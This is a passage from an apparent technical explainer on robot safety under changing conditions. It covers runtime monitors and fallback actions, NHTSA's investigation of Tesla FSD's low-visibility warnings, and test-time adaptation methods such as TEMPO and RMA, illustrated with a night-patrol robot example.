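The limit does not apply if the monitor receives information that differs between the worlds, such as the outcome of the robot's actions. Farid and colleagues demonstrated this with their drone. Its policy received only depth images, which do not show wind, so a detector based on the policy's outputs could not have detected wind from a fan. The wind pushed the drone closer to obstacles, which raised its measured cost. The task-driven monitor's confidence rose with the wind speed, and it raised an alarm at the highest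 setting, about 5 m/s.

A monitor can learn from near misses as well as crashes if the penalty rises gradually as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. In these flights, the drone's penalty rose from 0 at 300 mm from an obstacle to 1 on contact, so passing at 150 mm gave a penalty of 0.5. This approach requires a sensor that can measure near misses, and the drone relied on a motion-capture system that tracked all the positions in the room.

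A robot can also act to get informative feedback. The patrol robot could brake briefly at a safe spot to measure how well it stops, which it cannot measure without braking. From 1 m/s, it stops within 0.5 m if it can brake at 1 m/s², but needs 2.5 m if ice reduces this to 0.2 m/s².

Smaller effects take much longer to detect. With the formula of Farid and colleagues and a 5% limit, 10 runs are enough to raise an alarm if the average cost is 0.4 above the bound, but 150 are needed if it is only 0.1 above. At two laps a day, the patrol robot would take 75 days to complete 150 runs, and by then the season would have changed as well.

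## What the robot does after an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot has to act even though its policy may no longer be reliable. Standing still is also an action and has its own risks. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should design the monitor together with the fallback, which is whatever the robot does after an alarm. Every fallback relies on a person or on some part of the robot that still works when the policy doesn't.

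| Response | What must still work | Where it can be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The brakes, and a sensor that detects obstacles within the shorter stopping distance | On a motorway where everyone else drives fast |
| Stop | The brakes, and a place where standing still is safe | In flight, or in a motorway lane |
| Look again | A lamp or viewpoint that adds new information, and time to use it | Close to an obstacle at speed |
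| Switch to another sensor | A sensor that the same condition doesn't affect | In dust that blocks both camera and lidar |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The controller's own inputs, such as odometry | Over distances where its errors build up |
| Ask a person | A radio link, someone free to answer, and a safe way to wait | In flight on a low battery |
| Hand over control | An alert that the driver notices, and time to take over | When the driver isn't watching the road |

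### Slowing down and stopping

The patrol robot can safely drive at up to 2 m/s when its headlamp reveals holes 3 m ahead. If fog shortens that view to 1 m, the limit falls to 1 m/s. Slowing down also sharpens the images. At night, a turn that smears each point over 12 pixels smears it over 3 when made at a quarter of the speed.

Slowing down keeps the robot out of a hole only if it can still detect the hole within the last metre. If its detector mistakes wet soil for shadow at every distance, the robot will drive into the hole even at the lower speed. A robot that can't identify what caused the alarm can't determine whether slowing down will help.

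The patrol robot can also stop, keeping its lamp on so that cyclists can see it. This blocks the path and leaves its lap unfinished, but is unlikely to hurt anyone. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air. It may be able to hover, but this drains the battery and requires an estimate of its position, which may come from the camera that has just failed. For a delivery drone whose object detector has become dangerously inaccurate, Sinha and colleagues suggest landing or flying on in a safe but limited way. They warn that a drone with poor sensing might land on a busy road.

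An automated car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. Suppose fog limits visibility to 80 m, and the next car arrives at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 45 m before braking starts and would need another 75 m to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 22 m/s. Pulling over onto the hard shoulder would be safer, but the automated car would have to find the edge of its lane in the same fog.

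### Looking again and switching to a backup

At night, the patrol robot should normally take a one-minute detour round a dark patch, which has a 48% chance of being a hole that would delay it by five minutes. If the robot has a second lamp on a short arm, it can first light the patch from the side. This check takes 0.1 minutes and is correct 95% of the time, whether or not there is a hole. The robot then takes the detour 48.2% of the time and drives into an undetected hole 2.4% of the time. The average delay is 0.1 + 0.482 × 1 + 0.024 × 5 = 0.70 minutes, which is less than the one minute for always taking the detour.

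A second look is useful only if it can correct the error of the first. Another image taken from the same position a tenth of a second later will probably lead to the same error. The robot also needs an estimate of how reliable the second look is in the current light, and it may have learned that estimate in daylight.

Switching to lidar or radar, which don't need visible light, similarly requires that the backup sensor fail under different conditions from the camera. If the camera and the lidar each fail on 5% of laps, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25%. If half of the camera's failures come from dust that also blocks the lidar, both fail on at least 2.5%, ten times as many. Each sensor's average reliability is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how often they fail together.

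The simplest backup controller for a teach-and-repeat robot ignores the camera and replays the taught speeds using odometry alone. If the path has half a metre to spare on either side, the patrol robot could drive about 12 m this way at the drift rate Krajník and colleagues measured. That would be enough to pass a single dark tree, but not a 20 m stretch of them.

For robot arms, Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing the learned policy's grasp with one from an older, non-learned method, or checking it with additional sensors. The arm can also leave an unfamiliar object where it is, which is often better than dropping it, since picking up an object from a table is usually not urgent.

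### Asking a person

A robot that asks for help on every lap could complete all of them, so its success rate means little without the number of requests. The table compares two monitors with a robot that always asks, over 1,000 night laps. It assumes that the patrol robot would leave the path on 100 of these laps without help, and that a person who answers in time always saves the lap. The first monitor catches 80% of failures before they happen and raises a false alarm on 5% of good laps. The second has a lower threshold, so it catches 95% of failures but raises a false alarm on 20% of good laps.

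| Alarm setting | Needed requests | Unneeded requests | All requests | Laps that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 80 | 45 | 125 | 20 |
| Low threshold | 95 | 180 | 275 | 5 |
| Ask on every lap | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold saves 15 more laps but adds 150 requests, or ten for each lap saved. At three minutes per request, the operator's work rises from about 6 hours to nearly 14. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be. The extra work might be justified if the robot could end up in a pond, but hardly if it would only get stuck in a flower bed.

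These detection rates are generous. Rajaprakash and colleagues' monitor caught perhaps one failure in five on a real arm. With a monitor like that, about 80 of the 100 failures would happen before anyone was asked to help, no matter how skilled the operator was.

Nightfall can also make many robots request help at once. If one operator looks after 20 robots, darkness triggers an alarm in all of them together, and each needs three minutes of attention, the last robot waits 57 minutes. One operator would have seemed enough based on an average of a few requests an hour. Each robot therefore needs a safe way to wait, which again depends on whether it can stop.

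The operator also needs information the robot lacks. A person who sees only the robot's black camera image can't see the hole either, but may know that workmen dug up the path that morning. Icy gravel looks the same as dry gravel in the robot's images, but the operator could check the temperature.

### Judging the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues use problems like these to argue that engineers should judge a robot as a whole system instead of measuring how accurate each learned model is on unfamiliar data. An accuracy score counts each missed object as one error, but a drone may be unaffected if its detector misses an unfamiliar bird in the distance and may crash if it misses a nearby tree. The effect of an error also depends on the drone's speed, its other sensors and its fallback, which are not part of the model. Sinha and colleagues apply the argument to three timescales.

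On the shortest timescale, that of a single decision, a monitor has to predict whether the current input will make the whole robot perform badly, early enough for the fallback to work. The monitor's threshold therefore depends on the fallback. If the patrol robot can stop within a metre, its alarm can come later than that of a drone that needs half a minute to find a place to land. The monitor can use sensors that the model does not use.

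During a task, errors tend to cluster, as the patrol robot's failed matches did under one row of trees. Engineers usually train a vision model on shuffled images from many trips, but a car may meet only one kind of weather on any one trip. A detector that misses obstacles in 10% of frames on average may therefore miss every obstacle on a foggy trip.

The robot can also act to keep conditions familiar. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid sharp manoeuvres where it has little data on how it moves. The patrol robot could take a lit path instead of a dark one, or finish its lap before dusk, so that it needs its fallback less often.

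The longest timescale is the cycle in which engineers deploy a robot, collect data from it, retrain it and deploy it again. They can't store or label everything, so they have to choose what to keep. According to Sinha and colleagues, keeping only the recordings from just before an accident is not enough, because a reliable robot has extremely few accidents even when its models often make mistakes. Simply adding new recordings to the old training set may leave the models relying on misleading features. If engineers then optimise the average score, the robot may get worse in rare conditions, such as on a dark path, while improving in common ones.

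The fallback also affects what data the robot collects. A patrol robot that stops whenever it gets dark will collect many images of the spot where it stopped and none of the path beyond. It will be no better prepared the following night unless someone drives it along that path in the dark.

The argument is a research agenda with imagined examples, a delivery drone and a household arm, so it doesn't show how much safer a robot becomes when its designers follow it. In 2022, Sinha and colleagues thought that how to connect monitors reliably to fallbacks in complex robots was greatly understudied, and that safety guarantees were virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions. Testing the whole robot also has practical drawbacks, because failures may be too rare to measure in a few hundred runs, and engineers still have to test the parts separately to find the cause of any that occur.

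### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

In many cars on the road, the driver is the fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether FSD warns drivers in time when its cameras can't see well enough.

Four crashes prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the analysis, counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It lists six more recent incidents for review.

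FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

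The conditions at issue are glare, fog and airborne dust, so the crashes are not evidence about nightfall itself. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. Oncoming headlamps might fall under the definition, since it includes light sources, but an ordinary dark road probably would not. In both this case and the patrol robot's first night, the camera delivers less information than the policy needs, and the monitor may not detect this.

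Tesla's response to the findings appears mainly in NHTSA's summary closing the earlier evaluation. Tesla began to develop an update to the detection program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA wrote the summary, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the camera's problems with glare.

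In connection with a separate FSD investigation, Tesla has argued that it repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to an article published by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group. The July letter questions whether Tesla's other messages are consistent with this. It asks Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a video, shared by Elon Musk, of a driver making espresso on the road. In 2025, NHTSA had also raised concerns about a function that recommends switching the system on when the driver may not be able to supervise it continuously.

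An investigation is not a finding of defect. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The count of nine crashes doesn't give a crash rate either. It may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data that, in the agency's view, may have led to under-reporting. A crash rate for fog or glare would also require the mileage driven in those conditions, but in its July letter the agency asked only for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

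Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter's 24 questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. One of the delayed answers should give the time between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash. The investigation was still open on 6 August, when the agency granted the extension, and there seems to have been no recall or closure since.

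### What a late warning costs

A car at 30 m/s travels 30 m for every second that a warning is late, and another 30 m for every second the driver takes to notice the alert, look at the road, understand the situation and brake. Braking at 6 m/s², it then needs 75 m to stop. If the warning is d seconds late and the driver takes t seconds to take over, the total distance is 30(d + t) + 75 metres.

| Driver's takeover time (assumed) | Warning on time | 1 second late | 2 seconds late | 4 seconds late |
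|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 120 m | 150 m | 180 m | 240 m |
| 3 seconds | 165 m | 195 m | 225 m | 285 m |
| 5 seconds | 225 m | 255 m | 285 m | 345 m |

Suppose glare blinds the cameras when a stationary car is 200 m ahead. A driver who needs three seconds to respond can still stop if the warning comes one second late, but hits the car at about 17 m/s (62 km/h) if it comes two seconds late. If the warning comes only one second before impact, even a driver who needs 1.5 seconds hits the car at full speed.

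An average takeover time would not show whether a warning is early enough, because the slowest drivers need the most notice. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its research on reaction times, including how it recruited the participants. Recruitment matters because volunteers who expect an emergency in a simulator may react faster than a driver who has been reading messages for twenty minutes. NHTSA also asks for both intervals that make up d: the time from when something first obscures the view until the system recognises it, and the time from then until the system alerts the driver.

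The form of the alert affects t. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, could easily take longer to notice a silent yellow message than a red one with a chime.

Lowering the threshold would warn drivers earlier but also cause more false alarms. If the cameras dangerously lose their view once in 100 hours of driving, and the system gives a false alert in 1% of the other minutes, drivers will get about 60 false alerts for every real one. Many would presumably learn to ignore the alerts, which would lengthen t again. The letter therefore asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

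The car could also slow down by itself while it alerts the driver. At 20 m/s, it travels 20 m each second and needs 33 m to brake, so a driver who gets the warning two seconds late and needs three seconds to respond can stop within 133 m, instead of 225 m at 30 m/s. But at a gentle 2 m/s², slowing from 30 to 20 m/s takes five seconds and 125 m, so the car has to detect the loss of visibility well before it reaches the obstacle.

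## Adapting to new conditions during operation

Slowing down or asking for help can get the patrol robot safely through its first night, but neither will make it drive better on the second. To improve, it has to adapt while it works. It can keep its network weights fixed, estimate what has changed, and pass the estimate to a policy trained to use it. It can also update the weights. Test-time adaptation updates them without labels or rewards from the new condition.

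### Inferring the ground from recent movement

A walking robot usually has no sensor for how slippery the ground is or how much its load weighs, but both affect how it moves. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this to make a four-legged robot adapt as it walked. (RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation.)

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) describes how the method trains a robot in two phases. In the first, a simulator provides facts that a real robot could not measure, such as the friction of the ground. An encoder network compresses these facts into a short vector z, and the policy learns to choose actions from the robot's state, its last action and z. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to output the same z from only the robot's recent states and actions. On the real robot, the adaptation module replaces the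 encoder, and the robot adapts only through changes in z because all the weights stay fixed.

Suppose the patrol robot commands a speed of 1 m/s but moves at 0.95 m/s on gravel and only 0.6 m/s on wet leaves. It cannot sense slipperiness directly, so it needs a memory of recent speeds to infer it. After a few slow readings, its adaptation module would output a z typical of slippery ground, and the policy would brake earlier.

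Kumar and colleagues trained their policy entirely in simulation. A real robot then used it to walk over rocks, sand, grass, stairs and slippery surfaces without further training. But z is based only on the robot's recent movement, so it can reflect ice only after the robot steps on it, and it contains no information about an unlit hole ahead.

Murillo-González and Liu object that such methods need a lot of data, several training stages and information that may be available only in simulation. Their robot instead looks for moments when the same action in the same state starts to have a different result. If such changes happen about once in 100 steps, and a new reading is 100 times as likely after a change as before one, the odds that a change has happened are about even (0.01 × 100 to 0.99 × 1). A second such reading raises the probability to about 99%. The robot assigns a symbol to each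 situation it detects this way and uses the symbol as an input to its model of how it moves.

### Correcting a terrain model

A camera can provide information about slippery ground before the robot reaches it. Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICVFM*, combined image features with a few coefficients that the robot adjusts as it drives. The features come from DINO, one of the pretrained networks that helped Mallak and Maalouf's simulated cars at night. The model for a tracked vehicle is

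d ≈ (θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃ + θ₄Φ₄) u

Here u is the commanded forward and turning speed, and d is the difference between the vehicle's actual acceleration and the acceleration expected without the terrain's effect. A small network computes the matrices Φ₁ to Φ₄ from the image features and the vehicle's speed. The network's weights are fixed after training, and the vehicle updates only the four coefficients θ, 20 times a second.

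The training data came from 20 minutes of driving. The program repeatedly picks a random stretch of 1.2 to 30 seconds, calculates the coefficients that fit it best, and adjusts the network to reduce the remaining error. The network therefore learns corrections that work well once the coefficients have adapted. While the vehicle drives, each update to the coefficients gives older data less weight and reduces both the error in the predicted motion and the deviation from the planned path.

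An example with one coefficient shows why this helps. Suppose the patrol robot's network predicts that it will move at 0.95 times the commanded speed on gravel and 0.8 times on wet leaves, and the robot multiplies this prediction by θ, which starts at 1. At night the network misclassifies the wet leaves as gravel and predicts 0.95, but the robot measures 0.8. The correct θ is now 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. If each update halves the remaining error, θ falls to 0.92, 0.88 and then 0.86, and after three updates the corrected prediction is within 0.02 of the measured value.

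Lupu and colleagues tested a simulated night by uniformly darkening the images of sand, grass and ice in their simulator. The coefficients varied more than by day, but the vehicle still followed its commands with little error. It did worse when the researchers held the coefficients constant, so the features alone did not account for the result. (A reduction in error of about 90% that the paper reports compares the method with a controller without image features, in the environment it had trained in and not at night.)

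Uniform darkening, like dimming a simulated lamp, leaves out much of what makes a real night difficult. The real vehicles estimate their speed partly from camera images, so the measurements used to correct the coefficients could also become unreliable in real darkness.

The method did well on real slopes it had trained on. Over five runs with each controller, the typical distance from the planned position was 13.0 cm with coefficients alone and 6.1 cm with coefficients and image features. In an indoor test, the researchers repeatedly cut the speed of one track by 70%. The error was 10.2 cm without adaptation, 7.9 cm with coefficients alone and 7.0 cm with both. Most of that gain came from the coefficients, as expected, because a picture of the floor doesn't show that a track is failing.

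### Choosing among several policies

A robot can also carry several policies and find out which works best. In *Multi-Strategy Deployment-Time Learning and Adaptation for Navigation under Uncertainty*, Paudel, Xiao and Stein (2024) gave a simulated robot six policies for finding a goal in unfamiliar mazes. One was trained in advance, and one used no learning and treated unexplored space as empty. Two put an image translator in front of the pretrained policy, and two learned from scratch during deployment. The last four kept changing, so the robot was both choosing between policies and updating them.

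Trying each policy many times would be slow. After each trial, the robot therefore uses the map and images that it has just collected to simulate what the other policies would have done. Much of the maze remains unexplored, so the simulation gives only a lower bound on each policy's cost, which is the distance travelled. The robot then picks the policy with the lowest value of

max(L, C − c√(ln k / n))

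where L is the policy's average lower bound, C is its average cost when the robot used it, n is the number of those trials, k is the number of trials so far, and c sets how much the robot explores. The square root is large for a policy that the robot has rarely used, so that policy gets another chance.

Suppose c is 100 and the robot has completed ten trials, eight with policy A at an average cost of 200 and two with policy B at 240. The second term is about 146 for A and 133 for B, so a robot without the lower bounds would try B again. If the simulations give lower bounds of 150 for A and 210 for B, those bounds become the values, and the robot stays with A.

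The pretrained policy had learned in mazes where a green path led towards the goal, a blue path led to dead ends and the rest of the floor was grey. The table gives average costs over 50 trials. A standard bandit is a selection rule that uses no simulated trials. Refreshing means re-simulating the earlier trials whenever a policy changes.

| Maze | Standard bandit | Simulated trials, not refreshed | Simulated trials, refreshed |
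|---|---|---|---|
| Same colours as in training | 187.9 | 161.6 | 161.6 |
| Grey path to the goal, green floor | 183.7 | 189.3 | 165.0 |
| Blue path to the goal, green path to dead ends | 243.5 | 202.3 | 196.5 |

In the second maze, the image translator learned to swap green and grey back, which let the pretrained policy find the right path. The robot switched to the translated versions after the first update, at trial 10. Without refreshed estimates, it would have kept judging them by their early failures.

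In the third maze, the images looked much like those from training, so the translator learned to leave them almost unchanged, and the robot kept following green paths into dead ends. This is a concept shift, because the same image now required a different action. Only the policies learning from scratch could correct the robot's behaviour, using the dead ends and successful routes it had found. One of them became good enough after 30 trials. When Paudel and colleagues removed both policies, the average cost rose from 196.5 to 202.3. This increase of about 3% is small, partly because the better policy was available for less than half the test.

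The patrol robot could use the same approach to choose between its daytime policy, a version of that policy that uses translated night images, and a policy learning in the dark. This would not help if all three failed, and each policy that learns needs computing time. The simulated trials also require policies that plan on a map, because a network that turns images directly into steering commands would need images from positions where the robot never drove.

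### Predicting the robot's own actions

Updating the weights requires a training signal. A robot at night usually has no labels or rewards, but it does have a record of its own commands. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) used these commands as labels in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*.

Their network has an encoder E, which turns an image into features, and two further parts that use those features. One part chooses the action. The other, P, receives the features of two successive images and predicts the action taken between them. If the images are oₜ and oₜ₊₁ and the action was aₜ, the loss is

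L = ‖aₜ − P(E(oₜ), E(oₜ₊₁))‖²

During training, the network learns to earn reward and predict actions at the same time. During deployment it receives no reward, so after every step the program adjusts only the encoder and the part that predicts actions, to reduce the prediction error. The part that chooses actions stays fixed but receives features from the updated encoder.

Suppose the patrol robot turns 5° to the left at dusk, but P predicts 2° because the encoder no longer picks up the edges of the path properly. The program changes the encoder until the features show the turn again. Predicting the next features from the action would be a worse task, because an encoder that outputs zeros for every image would make the prediction perfect without showing which way the robot turned.

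Hansen and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated movement tasks with random colour changes. The table shows the total reward for four of them. The last two columns come from runs ten times as long.

| Task | Trained with varied colours | Predicts actions, fixed weights | Predicts actions, updated weights | Fixed weights, long run | Updated weights, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 594 | 406 | 468 | 3,830 | 5,505 |
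| Walker, stand | 715 | 743 | 797 | 7,832 | 8,566 |
| Cartpole, balance | 867 | 835 | 848 | 7,746 | 7,670 |
| Finger, spin | 465 | 757 | 803 | 7,249 | 7,496 |

Updating the weights raised the average score in all nine tasks, though some gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. In six of the tasks, it worked better than training on varied colours. In the walking task, the gain grew from 15% in a run of normal length to 44% in a long one, so the updates did not gradually make the policy worse.

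The researchers also reported gains in a simulated maze with changed textures and lighting. Predicting actions worked better for continuous movements than for the maze's few separate choices, so there the network instead predicted how far an image had been rotated (0°, 90°, 180° or 270°). On a real robot arm trained in simulation, the method coped with several changes of surroundings, including continuously changing disco lights.

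These results are several years old, but a newer network trained on the same signal would have the same limitation. The signal trains the encoder to capture how the robot moved, and a dark patch moves through the image in the same way whether it is a shadow or a hole. The patrol robot could therefore learn to predict its turns perfectly at night and still treat holes as shadows.

### Following nightfall in small steps

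For a robot that works through dusk, the change from day to night is gradual. *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments* (Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner, 2017) uses this gradual change to adapt a program that marks the drivable part of a road image.

They first trained an encoder and a labelling network on images with labels, then fixed both. A copy of the encoder adapts to the new images. Another network, the discriminator D, receives features and estimates the probability that they came from the original labelled condition. With f_S for features from that condition and f_T for features of the new images, the two losses are

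discriminator: −E[log D(f_S)] − E[log(1 − D(f_T))]

copied encoder: −E[log D(f_T)]

where E[…] means the average. As in translating night images into day images, the two networks train against each other. If D gives a night feature a probability of 0.1, the encoder's loss is 2.3. At 0.5, it falls to 0.69. The fixed labelling network can then use the new features as if they came from the original condition.

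Each encoder starts from the weights of the previous one, so the encoder for early evening starts from the weights for late afternoon. Each step needs new images but no new labels. To save storage, the robot can replace the old images with a small generator that produces artificial features like those of the old images.

The researchers measured the benefit of small steps on handwritten digits squashed to half their height. Accuracy was 84.1% without adaptation, 87.1% after adapting in one step, and 89.9% with four intermediate heights, or 89.5% with the generator. Adapting once to all the heights together gave only 87.6%, so the extra data alone did not explain the gain. For roads, they used five drives from morning to night in the Oxford RobotCar data and report that small steps handled the change from day to night better than one large step.

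Matching the features of day and night can also create errors. In the earlier example, 1,944 of 10,000 path sections had dark patches by day, but only 376 did at night. An encoder that matched the two sets of features exactly would have to give another 1,568 night sections the features of a dark patch. Training would reinforce this mistake, because the discriminator compares how often features occur and has no information about where the holes are.

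Like gradual map updating, this method also needs the robot to keep driving through dusk.

### TEMPO: a frozen critic as a guide

Many reinforcement learning methods train two networks together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the total future reward of an action. Engineers usually discard the critic after training. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) keep the critic on the robot and use it to improve the actor during operation. Their method, TEMPO, never changes the critic's weights.

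In their basic version, QMAX, the robot stores recent observations and adjusts the actor so that the critic gives its actions higher values. TEMPO adds a term for the critic's uncertainty. For a batch of B observations o₁ to o_B, it minimises

L(π) = −(1/B) Σᵢ [Q(oᵢ, π(oᵢ)) + λ H(Z(oᵢ, π(oᵢ)))]

Here π(oᵢ) is the actor's action, Z is the critic's probability distribution over possible future rewards, and Q is the average of that distribution. H is the distribution's entropy, which is larger when the critic spreads probability over more values. The researchers set λ to 0.5.

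Suppose the critic predicts a future reward of exactly 10 for one action, and an equal chance of 9 or 10.6 for another. The averages are 10 and 9.8, so QMAX ranks the first action higher. The entropies are 0 and 0.69, so TEMPO's scores are 10 and 9.8 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 10.15, and TEMPO ranks the second higher. Under new conditions a very confident estimate can be wrong, and the entropy term makes the actor favour such estimates less strongly.

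TEMPO also changes which observations the robot stores. It gives each one a score of 1/(Q + ε), where Q is the expected reward and ε is a small constant, so observations with a low expected reward get high scores. When the memory is full, a new observation replaces the one with the lowest score if its own score is higher. To sample from the memory, the program subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and picks observations in proportion to what remains. For example, if three stored observations have expected rewards of 2, 5 and 10, their scores are about 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. After the subtraction, 0.4, 0.1 and almost 0 remain, so the program picks the first observation, which is the hardest, about 80% of the time.

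In the simulations, the memory held about 16,000 observations and took up roughly 3 MB. The robot made one small update every 128 steps, using about 2,000 of those observations.

### Tests on simulated and real walking robots

Alfarra and colleagues tested TEMPO on two simulated four-legged robots, the Go1 and Go2, and a humanoid, the G1. They trained most of the policies on flat ground without varying the conditions. They then made the ground rough or slippery, or attached weights to the torso or a calf. The table shows the Go2's average total reward, which was 25.6 on flat ground without a load.

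| Change | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg on a calf | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| 5 kg on a calf | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| 5 kg on the torso | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| 7.5 kg on the torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Rocks up to 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| Rocks up to 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

TEMPO did best in every row but recovered only about a quarter to a half of the lost reward. Adding the entropy term alone to QMAX raised its reward by 0.5 to 1.6, adding the new memory alone raised it by 1.0 to 2.3, and adding both raised it by 1.4 to 2.5.

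The researchers also combined a load with difficult ground in eight tests. The average reward was 11.2 without adaptation, 12.5 with QMAX and 14.1 with TEMPO. The largest gain, from 7.8 to 14.6, came when the robot carried 5 kg on its torso over rocky ground.

TEMPO also improved a policy that already used Rapid Motor Adaptation to infer hidden conditions. The policy had trained with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0, then ran with values of 0.1 to 0.2, among other changes outside its training range. Rapid Motor Adaptation helped, and updating the weights with TEMPO helped further, so the two approaches can complement each other.

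For the physical test, the researchers fixed weight plates to two of a Unitree Go2's legs. The robot adapted for four minutes using its own processor. At 50 steps a second and with the simulation's settings, this would allow fewer than 100 updates. The researchers then tested five movement commands, running five three-second trials of each. The average score rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, with gains from 2% to 15%. The robot needed one processor core for adaptation, two for running the policy and one for estimating its motion.

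The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Each step scores exp(−e²), where e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. By that formula, a robot that stood still when told to walk at 0.5 m/s would score about 117, while the adapted robot scored 95 forwards and 114 backwards. The paper may have left out a scaling constant. The comparison still favours TEMPO, but it doesn't show how well the robot walked, and three-second trials give little evidence about rare falls.

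Conditions often change more than once, so Alfarra and colleagues also made the loads and terrain steadily harder during a simulated run. TEMPO recovered faster than QMAX and settled at a higher reward. They then removed the load to test whether the robot had forgotten how to walk normally. After adapting to weights on the calf or torso, both methods matched the original policy as soon as the weights were removed, without further updates. This is encouraging, but the test covered only walking on flat ground in simulation, so it doesn't show whether the robot keeps a wider range of skills.

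None of these tests changed the light. Nightfall would barely change TEMPO's inputs, because the robot's 49 input values describe its joints, motion, previous action and command, and include no camera images. It would be a harder problem for a camera-based version, because darkness could cause the same errors in the critic and the actor. If the critic had learned that driving over dark patches is safe, it would guide the patrol robot into holes.

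### How adaptation can make a robot worse

A robot that creates its own training signal can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the patrol robot's daytime model gives each dark patch a 9% chance of being a hole. One simple form of self-training uses the more likely answer as a label, so the robot labels every patch "no hole" and trains on those labels. Its estimate might then fall to 5%, and later to 2%, even though the true figure at night is 48%.

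TEMPO's entropy term can reduce overconfidence, but it can't supply missing information. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong critic may make adaptation worse. Feedback from what happened is the better remedy, because observations alone can't distinguish two worlds that produce the same observations. In Paudel and colleagues' third maze, discovering dead ends corrected an error that the image translator could not. The patrol robot would need a similar signal from its wheels or from a safe close inspection, so that it doesn't have to learn by falling into holes.

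Another difficulty is that successive observations are nearly identical. At 50 steps a second, the last 16,000 observations cover just over five minutes. If the patrol robot spends those minutes on a smooth, lit path, a memory of recent observations contains nothing about the dark section before it. TEMPO's memory keeps difficult observations, and in the Go2 simulations this helped more than the entropy term in most cases. However, the scores of old observations can become outdated as the policy changes. Recalculating them periodically did not help in simulation, but the researchers expect it to matter more in long, varied real-world runs.

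Updates for one condition can also erase skills needed in another. Wulfmeier and colleagues protect daytime performance by leaving the original encoder unchanged and adapting a copy, which works as long as the robot switches back to the original in the morning. Another remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from its original version, but this can prevent useful changes too. When Alfarra and colleagues added such a penalty to QMAX with 4 kg on the calf, the reward fell steadily as the penalty increased, from 16.8 with no penalty to 15.6 with the strongest. Small updates and a fixed critic may have been enough to prevent forgetting when they returned the robot to flat ground, but a harder test could still reveal some.

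Updating a robot's policy during operation also makes its earlier safety tests less relevant. With an update every 128 steps, a robot running at 50 steps a second uses about 1,400 versions of its policy in an hour, and engineers may have tested only the first. A runtime monitor's threshold can also become outdated, especially if the monitor uses activations from the network being updated.

One remedy is to limit what can change. Lupu and colleagues' vehicle adjusts only four coefficients, and they prove that its tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a fixed bound. The proof assumes that the model's remaining errors are bounded, so it doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will avoid an obstacle it failed to detect. Another remedy is to test a new policy before it takes control. Paudel and colleagues do this by simulating earlier trials, and their robot did not use the adapting policies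 until they had improved. The test covers only places the robot has already visited, so a robot should also keep a tested policy to return to.

### Adapting on the robot or retraining offline

Engineers can instead collect the robot's night recordings, retrain the model on another computer and install the new version later. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from adaptation during deployment, because the robot improves only through a separate training process.

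| | Adaptation on the robot | Offline retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | From one step (Hansen and colleagues) to 30 trials (Paudel and colleagues) | Until engineers have collected data, retrained the model and tested it |
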